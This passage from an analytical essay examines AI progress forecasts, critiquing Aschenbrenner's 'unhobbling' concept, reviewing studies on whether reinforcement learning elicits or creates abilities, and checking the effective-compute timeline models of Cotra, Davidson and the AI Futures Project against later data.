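Aschenbrenner's table makes that cost look small. At the price he gives for GPT-4 at release, $60 per million output tokens, 3 million tokens cost $180. The table equates those tokens with 500 hours of work, so each hour costs 36 cents, compared with $120 for the engineer. Grok 4 costs about as little per hour on its cheapest tasks. But GPT-5 costs $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which would buy 2 million tokens an hour at GPT-4's price, over 300 times the table's rate. Part of an agent's bill is for rereading its own earlier work, so the real gap in reasoning tokens is smaller.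 Still, the table seems to describe tasks well within a model's ability, but the forecast is about tasks at its limit.

Reinforcement learning also makes training compute a less reliable measure. If Ord's ratio and Jones's rate both hold, 1 OOM of pretraining improves a model as much as 1.2 OOMs of thinking or 2.4 OOMs of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has used equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, then increases the latter tenfold. Total training compute rises 5.5x, or 0.74 OOMs, but the model improves only as much as it would from about 0.4 OOMs of pretraining. A forecaster who counts every FLOP equally would overstate the improvement by nearly a factor of two in OOMs. This estimate is rough because it combines a result from a board game with slopes from an unlabeled graph.

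The falling price of a given ability offsets some of the cost of longer thinking. If the price falls 5x to 10x a year, an ability that needs 10,000 times as much thinking as a short answer would, in four to six years, cost what a short answer costs now. But the count of orders of magnitude already includes much of that fall under compute and algorithmic efficiency.

In February 2026, Ord guessed that the boost AI progress gets from adding compute of all kinds would become about half as strong, and that progress would slow noticeably in 2027 or later. He did not rule out a new form of scaling that would replace the current ones. He also thought METR's time horizons might keep rising in the meantime, partly because of higher spending on each task, which would barely show up in a test that ignores cost.

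## Is unhobbling a sound category?

Aschenbrenner uses unhobbling to explain why GPT-4 did less in 2024 than he believed its base model could do, and how he expects chatbots to become coworkers by 2027. Both explanations assume that developers are mostly releasing abilities that pretraining has already produced. If developers are instead adding abilities, each one needs its own research and training, and growth in effective compute gives little reason to expect the new abilities by 2027.

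### Testing the definition

Aschenbrenner's definition in Situational Awareness gives three tests:

- **Latent ability:** the base model already has the ability before the change.
- **Low cost:** the change takes far less compute than pretraining did.
- **New uses:** the change makes the model useful for work it couldn't do before.

| Change | Latent ability | Low cost | New uses |
|---|---|---|---|
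| Chat tuning | Mostly yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool use | Yes for operating the tool, no for what the tool supplies | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | Disputed | At first, but less so as training grows | Yes |
| Long-term memory in files | Yes for reading and writing notes, no for the stored information | Yes | Yes |
| Learning on the job | Within one session, but not across sessions | Unknown | Yes, if it works |

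Chat tuning comes closest to passing every test. Ouyang and colleagues got part of its benefit by adding a few examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so GPT-3 must already have had some of the ability.

Tool use fits the idea of unlocking latent abilities less well. A browser gives the model information it never saw in training, and a calculator does arithmetic the model may be unable to do. Only the skill of using them could have been latent. Aschenbrenner's own summary lists giving models tools alongside unlocking their latent abilities, so his category included both from the start.

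Reasoning qualified as unhobbling in 2024 because post-training still used only a tiny share of training compute. At the growth rate Epoch AI cites, post-training compute would match pretraining compute within a year, and a forecaster should then count it as training compute rather than unhobbling.

Unhobbling is distinct because it should take little compute and release abilities the model already has, but the harder cases fail on these two points. Whether a change opens new uses doesn't help define the category, because larger training runs open new uses too.

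### The line with algorithmic efficiency

Aschenbrenner counts better base models as algorithmic efficiency and improvements to a finished base model as unhobbling, but he doesn't keep to this rule. He discusses reinforcement learning and self-play under algorithmic efficiency, as ways around the shortage of training text, and reinforcement learning again under unhobbling, as a way to teach models to think for longer. He lists longer context as unhobbling but also calls it a large gain in compute efficiency. Memory appears in both categories too. It is first on his list of what models still lack, and in a footnote on the data shortage he points out that models have no good way to move what they learn from a prompt into their parameters.

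Mid-training, a stage of further training on selected data between pretraining and final tuning, makes it even harder to separate algorithmic efficiency from unhobbling. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that its purpose may be to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. She cites work in which models that scored higher before reinforcement learning ended up weaker after it. A developer may therefore choose the base model with the lower score. Estimating algorithmic efficiency from base models alone would miss the gain that appears after reinforcement learning, and looking only at finished models would not reveal how much of that gain to call unhobbling.

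### Blaming every failure on hobbling

Aschenbrenner places GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-school student. He acknowledges that it fails at some tasks such a student can do, but attributes most of these failures to hobbling and says the "raw intelligence" is mostly there.

Critics have called it a soft retreat to blame GPT-4's failures on hobbles. This replaces the claim that GPT-4 performs like a smart high-school student, which its failures count against, with the weaker claim that it would perform that way without its hobbles. No failure can refute the weaker claim, because a defender can always blame a hobble that nobody has fixed yet. The "smart high-school student" label on the graph then describes a hypothetical model, though readers will naturally apply it to GPT-4 itself.

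One defender replied that the gains are hard to measure but have a definite meaning, because each is equivalent to some increase in compute. The critic accepted that step-by-step reasoning and scaffolding make models better, but saw no reason to expect the gains to grow exponentially, and so objected to counting them in OOMs. This narrows the dispute to whether the gains can be extrapolated, but it doesn't answer the objection about raw intelligence, because a technique that improves a model doesn't necessarily show that the model was already at high-school level.

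A stronger reply is that the claim can be tested on a fixed base model. If GPT-4 already had an ability, removing the right hobble should reveal it without more pretraining. METR's tests partly support this, because OpenAI's post-training greatly raised the success rate of agents built on GPT-4. Aschenbrenner also named several hobbles in advance. One was that models mostly answered without thinking first, and reasoning models have since improved greatly by thinking before they answer.

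But METR's best GPT-4 agent still failed 62% of the tasks. Aschenbrenner gives no way to tell which of those failures needed another fix and which needed a better base model. He could have made the claim testable by listing tasks that GPT-4's base model would eventually do without further pretraining. The objection succeeds against the high-school label, but not against the evidence that post-training and scaffolding bring large gains.

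The critics also object that the scale changes meaning. A preschooler's most important ability is learning, which GPT-2 could not do in any comparable way, so comparing the two covers only a few language skills. Yet Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers at the other end of the scale to learn from experience. Unhobbling has to supply this ability somewhere in between, and he never shows that it was latent in the models.

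### Whether post-training releases abilities or creates them

Nathan Lambert holds a view close to Aschenbrenner's. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviors that the base model already has. He rejects the idea that it only teaches style. His team raised a small open model's average score from 35 to 48 by improving its post-training while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

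Lambert's main evidence is how little data reinforcement learning needs. Developers had tried to teach models math with up to 14.3 million worked examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems then produced much better results. This comparison overstates the difference in data, because a model attempts each problem many times and learns from all the attempts. Lambert concedes that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to the skill in pretraining. That assumption may be useful to engineers, but it isn't evidence that the skill was latent.

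Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is 1%, a model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises p to 50%, the chance on a single attempt rises by 49 points, but the chance within 256 attempts rises by only 8. Measuring success over a large number of attempts, k, therefore helps to distinguish a new ability from greater reliability at an old one.

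The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems they found at least one solution with sound reasoning.

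This is the best evidence for the elicitation view, though it comes from fairly small open models and the methods available in early 2025. A latent ability is also of little use until someone elicits it. Few users can check 256 answers for the right one, so raising the chance that a single answer is right from 1% to 50% is a large practical gain even if the model learns nothing new.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning did more than this. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar whose rules replace short strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and earned a reward only if that letter was right. On harder problems the step-by-step solution was too long to fit, so the model needed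 shortcuts that pretraining had not included, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none in the two hardest groups. Afterward it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then discovered valid shortcuts and reused them. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar effect when trained to simplify logic circuits. It learned solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training, and some of its shortcuts carried over to problems unlike those it had practiced on.

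These results don't contradict those of Yue and colleagues if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do, as Qu argues. She distinguishes three situations:

- The model occasionally produces a complete solution, and reinforcement learning makes it more reliable.
- The model can carry out each step but rarely or never combines them, so training has to build the combination.
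- The model lacks some of the steps and has to learn them first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 47120 into 71204 and then 01204. She taught three small models each operation separately until they made almost no mistakes, then trained them with reinforcement learning on sequences that mixed the two. Some versions also saw 100 worked examples of mixed sequences beforehand. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

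| Model | Operations taught separately | With 100 mixed examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% |

Two of the three models knew every step but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never found a complete solution that could be rewarded. Gemma improved because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began, with 64 attempts at each. A hundred examples made complete solutions common enough for all three models to improve.

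The reward also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular line from a film. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced the line in about 3.5% of attempts learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% did not. They report that partial credit for getting closer can teach a model a behavior it almost never showed before.

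Theory also suggests that all-or-nothing rewards have limits. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), any post-training method that learns only from final outcomes may, in the worst case, have to check exponentially many answers to improve much on the base model. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that some problems stay unlearnable even when the model earns some rewards on them.

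These controlled experiments use small models and mostly artificial tasks, so they can't settle how much reinforcement learning added to frontier models. They do show that a "latent" ability can be either one that a model sometimes displays or one that it could assemble from parts. Aschenbrenner's account of long reasoning fits the second meaning. He writes that models have most of the raw capabilities but need a few extra skills to put them together, and a footnote adds that this will require "a new kind of training". So by his own account, models did not already have the ability to work alone for weeks and would need training to gain it.

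### How to show that an ability was latent

The most direct evidence is a base model that performs the task without further training. A researcher could look for it as follows:

1. Sample the base model many times, with and without worked examples in the prompt.
2. Check the reasoning as well as the answer. Answers on the AIME math exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.
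3. If no complete solution appears, supply the first few steps of a correct one and see whether the model can finish. Qu calls a plot of these results a handoff curve. A large improvement suggests that the model can carry out the remaining steps but struggles to assemble the whole solution alone.
4. Test each step separately.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts, its true success rate is probably below about 0.3%, but it may not be zero. Testing steps separately can also mislead. Some of Qu's models had seen one operation only inside mixed sequences, and they used it correctly there but failed almost every time when she tested it alone.

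Rapid learning is also weak evidence that a model already had a skill. A model that masters a skill after a little training may have had it all along, or it may have had the parts and learned to combine them quickly.

The abilities that matter most for the forecast are the hardest to test this way. Even if Ord's estimate of $120 an hour for GPT-5 held for longer work, 1,024 attempts at one 40-hour project would cost about $5 million. Leading companies also rarely let outsiders use their base models. The claim that models have a latent ability to do projects that take weeks will probably remain an inference from shorter tasks.

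### Learning on the job

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and knows nothing about the company. He suggests that developers could "onboard" models by giving them very long prompts containing company documents, messages and code.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the missing ability is much larger than this. He spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for simple podcast jobs, such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 and found that, unlike his human editors, they did not improve with feedback. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when the session ended. Written summaries didn't solve this, because they left out the reasons behind earlier decisions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away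 after one mistake and giving written notes to the next.

At Aschenbrenner's rate for converting tokens into working time, six months of work comes to about 6.2 million tokens. The longest prompts of 2024 exceeded 1 million, a gap of less than 1 OOM, so length is probably not the main obstacle. A model also has to use that much material well, and much of what an editor learns is never written down.

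Dwarkesh saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped in 2025. On this view, learning on the job needs a new method, and calling its absence a hobble understates the problem.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people and models differ in degree in how they learn on the job. People learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thinks models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from, but that both are improving. He also argues that something other than learning on the job limits AI on most useful tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI that codes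 better than any person to speed up research, so that flexible learning arrives much sooner. He gave flexible learning even odds of arriving by the end of 2028.

Both replies assume that AI can automate most of AI research before it learns as people do. Dwarkesh might well reject this, since he doubts that AI systems can work as real employees without building up context over time. If his doubt also applies to AI systems working as researchers, Kokotajlo's acceleration cannot begin until someone has largely solved the learning problem it is supposed to solve. Greenblatt's reply is stronger because he explains how AI could get around slow learning. A developer can train one model on far more practice than any person gets, then run many copies of it.

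In December 2025 Dwarkesh used this kind of training to argue against short timelines. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces his point that companies were paying for simulated environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn such skills for themselves, the effort is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

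The argument leaves out a third possibility, suggested by a reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, that practice in enough different environments might teach models how to learn. This can be tested by checking whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster without further training. If they do, learning on the job could emerge from existing methods. Dwarkesh expected gradual progress, with early versions in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years later.

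### The stock of easy fixes

Aschenbrenner concedes in his addendum that unhobblings are "likely finite". A developer can teach a base model to hold a conversation only once, and later improvements to the same skill will tend to be smaller. This limit is less of a problem for a forecast that ends in 2027, because he relies on three particular changes: onboarding, longer thinking and the ability to use a computer.

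But the remaining changes may be harder than the ones developers have already made. Aschenbrenner calls computer use perhaps the most straightforward of the three. Dwarkesh disagrees, because pretraining has no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet, and a model might have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. His argument suggests that much of the ability was not latent in the models. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding the receipts and emailing people for missing invoices.

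Lambert gives the best reason to expect the stock of latent ability to last. He argues that larger base models can absorb more kinds of post-training, so each new base model gives developers more to work with. Yue and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much remains in a given model. They take the base model's success rate within 256 attempts and subtract the trained model's success rate on one attempt. This gap remained large for all six reinforcement learning methods they tested, so developers had plenty left to release in 2025, at least on problems with checkable answers.

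If new base models do create new opportunities for unhobbling, then unhobbling depends partly on the growth of effective compute. Slower growth in compute after 2030 would then reduce the gains from unhobbling too, so a forecaster could not count on those gains to make up for the slowdown.

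## How the effective-compute models of 2020 and 2023 fared

Aschenbrenner's method comes from two older models, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose assumptions can be checked against more years of data. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and chip prices fairly well but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra's median date for AGI was in the 2050s and Davidson's was in the 2040s, both later than many forecasters now expect. Since nobody has trained an AGI, we can so far test only the models' inputs, not their dates.

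### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report from 2020, Cotra estimated when a developer would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Her calculation has five steps:

1. Guess from biology how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce that amount.
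3. Estimate how fast the price of a FLOP falls.
4. Estimate how fast spending on the largest training run grows.
5. Find the year in which the largest affordable run meets the falling requirement.

The guesses in the first step, or anchors, differ enormously. Several start from the computing capacity of the human brain but assume different lengths of thought per training example. Training takes far less compute if each example requires a few seconds of thought than if it requires months. Another anchor is all the computation animals have done over evolutionary history, almost all of it by nematode worms. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

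Sources give slightly different medians for Cotra's original forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 2053. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 2050. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the input she had researched least. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match an old image classifier had halved every 16 months, a 1.7x improvement each year. An older study of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than these figures because researchers can't optimize directly for a system that doesn't exist yet, as they can for a fixed benchmark, and because transformative AI might require progress on several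 separate problems, such as vision and motor control.

The result was about 1.3x a year, a halving time of some 32 months, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 3.0x a year. In OOMs, her adjustment accounts for a bit less than a third of the error, and the rest was already in the image data. Alexander thinks the old classifier was an easy target, on which researchers had already found most of the improvements. Later work by Erdil and Besiroglu supports him to some extent, because it used a different method and found a faster rate, 2.5x a year, even for image recognition.

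### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson made two main changes to Cotra's model but kept its basic structure, in which AGI arrives once effective compute reaches a fixed requirement. His best guess for that requirement was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods.

Davidson replaced the assumption of steady algorithmic and hardware progress with a standard growth model from economics, in which progress depends on research input. For software, he assumed that each doubling of research input gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He also let AI automate research gradually. He guessed that AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10^32 FLOP of effective compute to train, 10,000 times less than AGI. Between these two points, each increase in effective compute automates more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up the next increase. Investment also accelerates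 once AI can do about 6% of tasks.

Alexander gives the new model's median as 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's, but the AI Futures Project says the model gave 2040 with Davidson's own settings.

One objection concerns how the model fills in the stages below 20%. The interactive version calculates them from the gap between 20% and 100%:

requirement for 5% = requirement for 100% / gap^(9.5/7)

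With Davidson's values this is 10^36 / 10^5.4, or about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. If a user decides that full automation is 1,000 times harder than Davidson assumed, but 20% automation is no harder, the requirement for full automation rises to 10^39 and the gap to 10^7. The requirement for 5% automation then falls to 10^39 / 10^9.5, or 3 × 10^29. Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks therefore cuts the requirement for the easiest ones by a factor of 12, and the surge in investment arrives about two and a half years earlier. A forecaster who thinks chatbots will soon do simple tasks but that the last tasks need something very different can't express that view properly without rewriting the code.

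### The growth rates against Epoch AI's data

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, and Alexander applies the results to Cotra as well:

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8x (0.44 OOMs) | 3.6x (0.56 OOMs) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x (0.11 OOMs) | 3.0x (0.48 OOMs) |
| Effective compute | 3.6x (0.56 OOMs) | 10.7x (1.03 OOMs) |

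The 2.8x for compute is the forecast total divided by the 1.3x forecast for algorithms. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, but neither allowed for longer training runs, which could explain the remaining gap in compute. Algorithms account for three quarters of the total error. Epoch's 3.0x for algorithms is uncertain, but the 1.3x forecast is below even 1.5x, the low end of the interval that Epoch calculated for Ho and colleagues' estimate. Forethought also puts the recent growth of effective compute at about 10x a year.

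Crox's update of the model starts from different figures, 2.5x for Davidson's original settings and about 12x for the observed trend. The 12x is higher than 10.7x because the update uses an Epoch estimate of 4x to 5x a year for physical compute instead of 3.6x. The difference is small in OOMs, 1.08 against 1.03.

The 2.5x matters more. In Davidson's original settings, world output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on AI chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips used for training grows 55%, which together give 1.9x a year. Research input to software grows 18% a year plus population growth, or about 1.25x after applying the 1.25 multiplier on doublings. The product is 2.4x, and slow improvement in chips probably accounts for the rest of the 2.5x. On these settings, the forecast for physical compute was also much too low, at roughly 2x a year when actual growth was at least 4x, and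 algorithms explain only a little over half of the error.

It isn't clear which baseline represents the two forecasts better. Alexander gives 3.6x both as the forecast for effective compute and as Epoch's figure for physical compute, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

GPT-3, released in mid-2020, was trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^36 FLOP was 12.5 OOMs away. Dividing that gap by the number of OOMs gained per year gives the years remaining until the forecast date.

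| Growth of effective compute | OOMs a year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x, original settings of Davidson's model | 0.40 | 31.5 | 2052 |
| 3.6x, forecast in Alexander's comparison | 0.56 | 22.5 | 2043 |
| 8.3x, the same with only algorithms corrected | 0.92 | 13.6 | 2034 |
| 10.7x, Epoch AI's data | 1.03 | 12.2 | 2032 |
| 12x, Crox's update | 1.08 | 11.6 | 2032 |

Neither model assumes constant growth, so the match with the published date of 2043 is a coincidence. The table supports Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to the fully corrected one. But if the correction starts from 2.5x, it gives growth of only 6x a year and a date in late 2036.

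### Where the date of 2030 comes from

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Crox's own results are less simple, because he made two changes:

| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The growth rates therefore account for about half of the shift, and a judgment about how much AI could already do accounts for the rest. Crox assumed that the models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that going from 1% to 100% takes 6 OOMs of effective compute. He estimated that those models used the equivalent of up to 10^27 FLOP with 2022 methods. Full automation would then need 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is a little over 5 OOMs more than those models used and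 almost 4 OOMs less than Davidson's 10^36.

Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data and explores values from 1% to 10%. His three scenarios, which also vary the gap and the growth rates, reach full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, with a mean of about 2030. The 2026 scenario now looks almost ruled out. In the 2035 scenario, 2024 models automate 1% of research tasks, the gap is 8 OOMs, and growth in both inputs slows sharply.

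His algorithmic rate is also more an observation than a prediction. He raised the growth of research input in Davidson's formula to 2.4x a year to match the observed trend of 3x a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He did not measure how fast research effort had grown, so the corrected model does little to explain why Davidson's rate was too low.

Other versions of the method also give earlier dates than the originals. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 at its median settings, and that updated versions of Davidson's model give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

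### One wrong parameter or a wrong method

Alexander concludes that Cotra had the right method and one wrong number. She assumed that scaling would drive progress and that better algorithms could be represented as a multiple of compute, and both assumptions have held up so far. He argues that even the strange anchors had little effect on the forecast, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain trained on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result.

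He also revisits Cotra's critics. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had objected that a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters. He was mainly referring to Moore's law, but he briefly mentioned the thin evidence on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that Cotra's uncertainty was too narrow because she used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. The warning was justified, because her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

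The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach. He expected new paradigms whose effects could not be expressed as a multiple of compute, and argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's date, either through such a paradigm or because deep learning succeeded quickly. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the shorter timelines but wrong to expect a new paradigm, since none has appeared so far. Alexander considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count as one.

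One critic replied that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Because GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute, the critic credits much of the recent speedup to longer thinking at run time, which Cotra's model does not account for. This is a good objection to the recalculated dates, which also leave out longer thinking. But longer thinking does not explain Cotra's original error, because Ho and colleagues found the same 3x rate in data on pretraining that ends in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

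The critic also objects to the anchors themselves. Multiplying guesses works well when each is roughly right. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the typical error of the product is 2^√5, or less than 5x. The method fails if one input has no connection to the quantity it is supposed to represent, and the critic thinks nematodes have no bearing on how much compute it takes to train an AI. Even if such guesses happen to cancel out in an average, that is no reason to trust the guesses that remain.

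This objection has more force than Alexander allows. Epoch's data confirm that he is right about the growth rates, but no data yet confirm a requirement of 10^36 FLOP or anything near it. He has only an impression that the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go. Crox had to lower the requirement by almost 4 OOMs to reach his date, which moved the forecast at least as much as the growth rates did.

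A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten also weakens the one-parameter account. When Cotra shortened her timelines, she listed about five changes to the model, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Another forecaster recalls adjusting the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median around 2030. The framework can give 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses the inputs. This makes it useful for finding where people disagree, but its date is only as reliable as those inputs.

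### From effective compute to time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project dropped the comparison with the brain. Its model, published in December 2025, still counts effective compute but sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizon. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate how fast effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, and use this to plot time horizon against effective compute instead of against the date.
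2. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Extend the curve to that horizon and read off the effective compute.
4. Simulate the growth of effective compute from the company's chips, its staff, its experiments and the help it gets from AI.
5. Find the date at which the simulation reaches the requirement.

After the Automated Coder, the model tracks improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI systems far exceed the best people.

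Most of the uncertainty is in the second and third steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, initially required a horizon of 3 years at an 80% success rate, while his colleague Eli Lifland has defended an estimate of 130 years. At the 5.5-month doubling time the authors then assumed, that difference alone amounts to two and a half years of progress.

The shape of the curve matters even more. In the model, each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The reasoning is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If each doubling takes the same amount of effective compute instead, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moves five years later, to 2034. One reviewer found that changing this setting could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Like Cotra's model, this one depends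 heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

"Effective compute" also means different things in different models, so a requirement from one can't simply be used in another. In this model, GPT-5 is 4 OOMs above GPT-4, while the ability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply a gap of about 2.7 OOMs, including reasoning.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Compute and time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From the assumption and these constant rates, they derive that the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute growth fell from 0.5 to 0.14 OOMs a year after 2030, as Aschenbrenner's figures imply, a doubling time of 4 months would become 14 months. The AI Futures model allows software alone to cause runaway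 acceleration, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's assumptions rule this out, so the two models differ most in the years after compute growth slows.

The December model gave much later dates than the one its authors had published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. For a somewhat stronger milestone, the superhuman coder, Lifland's median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change | Approximate delay |
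|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI help before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon | 1 year |

The first change partly corrected mistakes in the older model, which assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find and had a bug that made it overestimate how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The authors say these modeling changes affected their forecasts more than new evidence did.

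### The 2026 updates

The dates moved earlier again within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After new METR results, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut accounts for about six months, roughly a third of his shift.

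In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Uplift of 1x means no help, so the authors assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

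Here u is the uplift today and U is the uplift at which AI can replace the programmers. Kokotajlo uses 2x, 20x and a doubling time of 5 months. The result is 5 × log2(19), or 21 months. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4x, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | September 2027 |
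| Current uplift of 1.04x, his lower bound, from a METR study | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

These dates span about two and a half years, far less than the two-decade range that can come from varying the shape of the horizon curve. The main uncertainty is the current uplift, which researchers can at least measure. The survey figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its own study underestimated the uplift because enthusiastic users were less likely to take part.

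All three approaches gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo sees this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the full model uses the same simulation of effective compute each time. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

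Lifland and Kokotajlo also use intuition to adjust their dates after running the model. Lifland moves his later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data, while Kokotajlo moves his a month earlier. Lifland attributes the largest difference between them, apart from the model's parameters, to a feeling about how soon coding agents will be good enough.

The August update also gives effective compute a smaller role. By default, the website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The model still converts effective compute into this index, adding a constant number of points for each OOM of training compute. But the authors call the idea that a single amount of training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught".

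Their forecasts are now also conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments. A long pause in training could therefore delay the Automated Coder by years without showing that the forecast was wrong. To score the forecast, a reader would first have to estimate how much delay the pause had caused.

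## From the total to human-level ability: the 2024 forecast against events

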